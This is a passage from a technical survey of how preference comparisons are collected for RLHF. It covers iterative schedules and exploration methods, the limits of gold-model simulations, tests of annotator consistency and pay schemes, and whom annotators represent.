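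One schedule collected every comparison from the original policy. Another retrained both models from scratch after each 25,600 comparisons, and the fastest adjusted both after every 64. In a variant of the fastest schedule, 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted the winner of every possible pair among 16 answers to each prompt. The simulated annotator then compared the pair on which the predictions varied most. For a question about the sentiment of a sentence, this was meant to favor an informative pair, such as "positive" and "Neutral", over a useless one, such as "Positive" and "Positive sentiment".

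With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this variant matched the performance reached with 200,000 comparisons of the original policy's answers. A developer who works in large batches can't get this tenfold reduction, because the schedule with batches of 25,600 had not finished its first round at 20,000 comparisons. The researchers also project a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons, but that extrapolates well beyond their data.

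Earlier methods of this kind eventually collapsed during training. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small constant to every answer's training signal. If the reward model gives an answer a 60% chance of winning, its signal is +0.10 and the other answer's is −0.10. A constant of 0.01 would change these to +0.11 and −0.09.

With human annotators, such a schedule would bring back the delays and unchecked judgements of OpenAI's 2019 project.

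### Why the current policy explores too little

The simplest way to make a pair is to draw both answers from the current policy. But if the policy writes an excellent kind of answer only once in 1,000 attempts, 16 samples will include it 1.6% of the time, so annotators will rarely have the chance to choose it. Including another model's answers in the comparison doesn't reliably solve this, because models can differ enormously. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two Gemma models of different sizes.

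Ye and colleagues use two policies. The "main agent" is the best policy according to the comparisons collected so far. The "enhancer" is meant to produce answers that would be most informative to compare with the main agent's. Dong and colleagues use the same idea, but limit the enhancer's KL divergence from the main agent. For a language model, nobody can exactly calculate the uncertainty that makes a comparison informative, so developers vary the policy instead. Anthropic used snapshots, Meta varied the temperature, and Dong and colleagues used their best and worst samples.

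According to the theory behind their recipe, if the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of an answer, the number of rounds needed grows with d but not with the accuracy required, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error requires batches four times as large. Nobody has such a list of features for language, so developers can't use this result to decide how many rounds to plan.

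Another approach is optimism. Suppose no annotator has yet seen an answer that treats the wine stain with vinegar. The comparisons so far fit a reward model that scores it highly as well as one that scores it poorly. An optimistic method assumes the high score, so the policy tries the answer and annotators can settle the question in the next round. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, add a bonus to the reward model's training for this purpose:

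loss = Bradley–Terry loss − α · J*(r).

J*(r) is the highest value of the KL-penalised objective any policy can reach under the reward model r, and α sets the strength of the optimism. Adding a positive constant to every score would raise J* without changing any prediction, so the method also fixes the average score of a chosen set of answers at zero.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows how this can fail when both answers come from the optimistic policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, one worth 1 point and two worth nothing. There is a 4/9 chance that the first pair leaves out the good answer. The method may then keep comparing the two poor answers with each other because their value relative to the good one is uncertain, but these comparisons can't reduce that uncertainty. With β = 0.1 and rewards between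 0 and 1, there is at least a 16% chance that the policy stays half a point below the best one for about 11,000 comparisons.

Pairing each new answer with one from the original model can also waste comparisons. If two new answers score 8 and 6 points higher than the original model's answer, annotators will prefer them to the original 99.97% and 99.75% of the time, which hardly distinguishes the two new answers. If annotators compare the new answers directly, they will prefer the better one 88% of the time.

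Li and Yan therefore pair the current policy with the previous one, which is different but not far worse. They prove that this avoids the exponentially long delays, but their proof covers only a fixed list of answers with no prompts. Meta was already collecting comparisons of this kind for Llama 2, pairing old and new versions of the model to measure progress.

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) proves that the theoretical form of the bonus doesn't change the policy when used with the usual KL penalty. With some other penalties, it favours answers the original model already writes often. Practical versions had worked because they used approximations that altered the formula.

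Li and colleagues designed a bonus that favours rare answers. After three rounds, the best of the bonus's three variants raised one model's win rate against its starting version from 78.4% to 81.0%, and another's from 73.1% to 75.0%. On AlpacaEval 2, the variants scored between 24.9% and 28.3%, compared with 25.7% without a bonus. The gain was larger on mathematics, where the team trained on 12,000 problems that the starting model had failed to solve in two attempts. The average share of test problems solved within 16 attempts rose from 56.9% to as much as 62.8%. Exploration seems to help most where good answers exist but the policy rarely produces them.

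Exploration can also take more than one round to show a benefit, so a developer who judges a method after the first round might drop it too soon. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), the new exploration method trailed an existing one on AlpacaEval 2 after the first round. It led on all four measures after the second and third rounds, and its final lead on Arena Hard was 4.3 points.

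### From a gold model to people

A gold model gives an answer the same score no matter how many answers it has already scored. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists fatigue, expertise, instructions and interface design among the factors that change human judgements. Asghari and colleagues' simulation, which includes random choices, suggests that new comparisons still help when the judge is inconsistent. But the noise in the simulation never changes, whereas tired annotators may all start to favour the same shortcut.

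The advice to pool comparisons is the most sensitive to this difference. In the simulation, all 4,000 comparisons follow one standard. If a developer rewrites the guidelines after the second round, the old comparisons contradict the new ones, and a reward model trained on both learns a mixture of the two standards. Meta kept the guidelines in *CharacterFlywheel* largely stable for this reason. Researchers could simulate a change of guidelines by switching to a different gold model halfway through.

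Later rounds may also help less when people, rather than a gold model, compare the answers. As a policy improves, its answers become more alike in quality. A gold model can still rank two answers whose scores differ by a hundredth of a point, while annotators would choose almost at random.

The gold and proxy models are also both language models that give each answer a single score, so the proxy can match the gold model more closely than it may be able to match people. If annotators as a group prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that human preferences are sometimes cyclic in this way.

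A gold model's score also may not reflect quality once the policy has changed. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) warns that its gold model's agreement with human labels on a fixed set of stories doesn't make the model reliable on a policy's later answers. Meta's version 12, which overoptimised after several successful rounds, shows that a reward model built from people's choices can fail in this way. Wolf and colleagues could check their main result by asking people to compare a few hundred answers from the first and fourth rounds.

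## Tests of whether annotators' choices are stable preferences

Unlike a gold model, a person may judge the same two answers differently on another day. Most developers wouldn't have noticed such changes, because they compared annotators with one another or with researchers. A developer has to show the same person the same pair again to find out how stable a choice is.

### Asking the same person twice

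*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, had ten people judge the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first rated their preferred answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had rated it "slightly better".

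These figures are rough because there were so few participants, some of whom may have moved to "about the same" rather than switching to the other answer. Still, InstructGPT's annotators agreed *with one another* 72.6% of the time on a different task. Some of the apparent disagreement between people may therefore come from individuals answering the same question differently at different times.

Annotators' descriptions of answers may be more stable than their preferences. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were, then rated the same pair again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale.

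People can also fail to recognise their own choices. For *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers secretly swapped the chosen and rejected answers in four comparisons by each of 50 people, and 39 of them noticed none of the swaps. This doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because some people who missed a swap still gave reasons that fitted the answer they had chosen. But others defended the answer they had rejected, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence of a firm preference.

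### From no opinion to a firm one

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check whether labels express preferences before deciding how to combine them. The paper draws on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart, and called such answers non-attitudes. It places labels on a spectrum from non-attitudes, which carry no information about values, through preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever they notice, to genuine preferences.

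They tested the idea on two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers on a scale up to 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which one person had given the same answer to the same prompt two scores at least 15 points apart, and sorted the cases by likely cause.

| Category | Share of the 44 cases | Example | One person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 57% | A standard reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
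| Constructed preference | 32% | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement error | 9% | An answer that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 2% | Agreement with a user's view of people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 |

The shares don't show how common each problem is, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent scores. They also categorized each inconsistency by the subject of the prompt. They could think of no real preference about a greeting, so it is unsurprising that every inconsistency about greetings counted as a non-attitude. Unstable scores also don't prove that comparisons are unstable, since a person whose score for a greeting moves from 50 to 100 might still prefer it to a rude reply on both days.

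Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM annotator gave clearly different scores in 56.4% of cases where two prompts were very similar. That figure is a poor measure of consistency, because the answers often differed too. Of the 136 such pairs they examined more closely, only 65 had identical answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues used the other dataset, *PluriHarms*, to test sensitivity to wording. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built it by having 100 people in the United States each rate the same 150 prompts, many chosen because they were borderline, for harm from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, and found that 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Given two requests for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, one person rated one 100 and the other 0. But the average ratings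 of those two prompts also differed by 15 points, so many raters may have seen a difference in meaning that the researchers hadn't.

### What a consistency filter removes

In their best-known result, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing highly inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by over 13 points. They conclude that inconsistency isn't random error, because inconsistent annotators were also more lenient. Whether the filter removes noise or people with unusual views depends on how the researchers measured inconsistency.

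No annotator in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy. They divided the variance of a person's ratings within each theme by the variance expected in a random selection of that person's ratings. They took a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harm, so an annotator's ratings can vary within a theme without being inconsistent. Suppose half the privacy prompts ask for a stranger's address and half ask how to protect one's own data. A strict annotator rates them all 100 for harm, so the variance within the theme is 0, and so is its ratio to the variance across all prompts. A more discerning annotator rates the first half 100 and the second half 0, which gives a variance of 2,500. If this annotator also rates about half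 of all prompts 100 and the rest 0, the ratio is about 1, and they look unreliable despite never contradicting themselves. The measure could also create an artificial link with leniency, because someone who rates everything on a sensitive theme as harmful gets both a high average and a low ratio.

The headline figures also overstate the effect of filtering. The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. In simulated votes among five annotators, the majority verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when all five came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when all five came from the less consistent half. The published figure of 18.7% apparently adds the two, for a total of 28 prompts, though only the first count reflects filtering. Some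 borderline verdicts would probably change whichever half was removed, and the paper gives no result for a random half.

The filter therefore probably removes some people who are lenient or who judge case by case, and the data can't show how much noise it also removes. Demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted the ratio, so the filter doesn't seem to single out a social group, but it can still remove lenient people from any group. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

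Li and colleagues interpret disagreement in the same ratings as a sign of differing values. For example, people with more experience of online abuse tended to rate prompts as more harmful. But annotators' traits and the interactions between them explained only 7% of the variation in ratings, while features of the prompts explained 27%, so much of the rest could be noise.

*DisaBench* (2026) gives a clearer case of informative disagreement. Four annotators with disabilities each gave their highest harm ratings to the kinds of prompt closest to their own experience. Pairs of annotators judged 525 model answers and disagreed on 143, of which a fifth person judged 57 harmful. Dropping the disputed answers would have lowered the measured rate of harm from 23.6% to 17.5%.

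### Checking annotators without an answer key

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Humans Help LLMs* that preferences can't be checked against a correct answer. If 60% of careful people prefer one answer, an annotator who picks the other hasn't made a mistake. The developer can't judge individual annotators by the finished model either, because it learns from everyone's labels at once.

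Liu and colleagues, like Cai and Li, use η for attentiveness, which they define as the share of pairs that an annotator judges carefully instead of flipping a coin. Having an expert judge the same pairs reveals little about η when careful people disagree. On a pair that splits them 60 to 40, a careful annotator agrees with a careful expert 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and an annotator who flips a coin agrees 50% of the time. On three of the four datasets they analysed, an expert would have to inspect roughly 100 to 500 pairs per annotator. They point out that a company that could afford this every week could hire the experts to do the annotation.

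They propose repeating some pairs instead. The chance that an annotator makes the same choice twice is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ measures how much even a careful person wavers. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful annotator repeats 95% of choices and a coin-flipper 50%, however divided other people are.

This advantage depends on δ being small, which Liu and colleagues expect it to be. If the ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were paying full attention, their 68% implies a δ of 0.64. To tell an η of 1 from an η of 0.8 with a 5% risk of error either way, a developer would need about 110 repeated pairs if δ were 0.1, but about 1,900 if it were 0.64. At a δ of 0.64, the developer learns no more from a repeated pair than from an expert's judgement of a pair that splits careful people 80 to 20.

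Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5 to 8% of items a second time, preferably in a different session, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. Repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project, which is worth the money. However, 20 repeats can identify only very careless annotators, because someone who makes the same choice 80% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 60 to 95%.

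Repeating comparisons also can't reveal faults that an annotator shows consistently. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will match their earlier choices 100% of the time. Two annotators who interpret "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as comforting, may each do the same.

Repeated pairs would be especially useful over several rounds. If annotators judged a fixed set of first-round pairs again in every later round, the developer could see whether their standards had drifted. Ordinary comparisons can't show this, because the responses being compared also change between rounds.

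### Paying for consistency

Liu and colleagues also ask how a company should pay annotators for care it can't observe. Their model assumes that careful work takes effort and that annotators dislike risk, so they prefer a guaranteed wage to an uncertain one with the same average. They measure each payment scheme by how much less the company gains than it would if it could observe quality directly.

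A company can reward annotators for repeating their choices with a bonus for passing a threshold, such as 90 of 100, or with linear pay, which adds the same amount for every repeated choice. With n checked pairs, the company's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and 1/n under linear pay, which is the best rate any scheme can achieve. Raising n from 100 to 400 would cut the shortfall to about 44% of its previous size with the bonus and 25% with linear pay. A bonus motivates people mainly near the threshold. Someone safely above it has little reason to take more care, and someone just above it can lose the whole bonus through bad luck.

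Liu and colleagues proved and simulated these results but didn't try either scheme on working annotators. The results depend heavily on the assumption that careless annotators choose at random. A real annotator could earn full pay by always choosing the longer answer, which takes almost no effort. Honest annotators would also earn less in later rounds, because they would repeat fewer choices as the policy's answers became more alike. A company using linear pay would therefore need to include some test pairs in which the longer answer is clearly worse, and to adjust pay to the difficulty of the pairs.

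### Whom the annotators stand for

Whether a dissenting annotator is a problem depends on why the developer asked for their judgement. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators can extend the developer's own judgement to cases it has no time to assess. OpenAI's screening of annotators for agreement with its researchers suggests this role. Annotators can also provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority because of whom they represent, so their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if it disagrees.

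Suppose a user asks who won the 2020 US presidential election. One answer says that Joe Biden won, and the other declines to take a position on a controversial subject. Of 100 annotators, 70 choose the direct answer and 30 the refusal.

| Role of the annotators | Whom to hire | How to check them | How to treat the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who choose as the designers would | Against the designers' own labels | As errors, unless the designers prefer the refusal |
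| Evidence about a fact | People who know about elections | By their knowledge and their agreement with one another | As probable mistakes |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample | By how well the sample matches the public | As an estimate that 30% of the public want a refusal |
| Authority | A representative group chosen at random | By whether the selection was fair | As the losing side in a vote, if majority rule is fair here |

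Coyne recommends authority for this question. It has a factual answer, but whether a chatbot should refuse to give it is a matter of democratic legitimacy. But the comparison mixes two questions. Some of the 30 may want chatbots to stay out of politics, while others may believe that Biden lost. A vote can reasonably settle whether a chatbot discusses elections, but not who won one. This supports Coyne's broader advice to collect separate judgements for separate qualities. Coyne would have annotators provide evidence on whether a medication dose is correct and on what a community finds offensive, but would largely leave the model's tone to its designers.

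Consistency filters suit some annotator roles better than others. Dropping erratic annotators makes sense when they stand in for the designers or check facts. In a survey of public opinion, a filter introduces bias if it removes lenient people more often than strict ones. When annotators act as voters, excluding someone for changing their mind is even harder to defend, although Ghafouri and colleagues could reply that a label given without any opinion hardly counts as a vote.

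Annotators may not know whether to apply company policy or their own taste. InstructGPT's instructions asked for answers that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whose standard applied, and Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain low agreement between annotators. Such instructions could also make a single annotator inconsistent, if that person follows the policy one day and their own taste the next.

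None of the companies gave annotators authority in this sense, which would require a representative group and a developer willing to accept its decisions. Coyne warns that a company could claim to defer to independent judges or the public while keeping control, and so appear to pass on responsibility for the model's behaviour.

### When noisy labels are good enough

Developers can reply that a reward model learns from many labels, so each one needn't be stable. Suppose 70% of careful people prefer answer A to answer B, and annotators accidentally reverse their choice 20% of the time. Annotators still choose A in 62% of comparisons. The reward model underestimates the gap, but it ranks A first, and more comparisons make that ranking more certain. In Meta's three-annotator experiment, single judgements trained reward models about as well as unanimous ones, which fits this argument.

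*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) describes a test in which researchers labelled 400 items from Anthropic's 2022 dataset a second time as unhelpful, harmful or acceptable. Cohen's κ was 0.50, which corresponds to agreement on about 70% of the items, but the total in each category hardly changed. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which noisy labels significantly harmed training. This can happen even when the totals are stable, because a developer with a fixed number of comparisons loses information to noise and may need more comparisons to make up for it.

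Shared errors don't average out in this way. If 40% of annotators pick the longer answer, B, without reading either one, A wins only 42% of the time.

The reply therefore works for questions with a shared standard and no obvious shortcut, such as whether a program does what the user asked, provided annotators run the program. It can fail even on factual questions when the wrong answer looks more impressive, as happened when Anthropic's annotators liked invented web links. For tone and style, it works if the developer wants to satisfy average taste.

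On contested questions, averaging annotators' choices removes the noise but leaves the disagreement. If 70% of people consistently want the direct answer about the election and 30% want the refusal, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the direct answer a reward 0.85 higher. With a β of 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the best policy then gives the direct answer about 4,800 times as often as the refusal. Every annotator has a stable preference, but the policy almost never gives the answer that 30% of them want.
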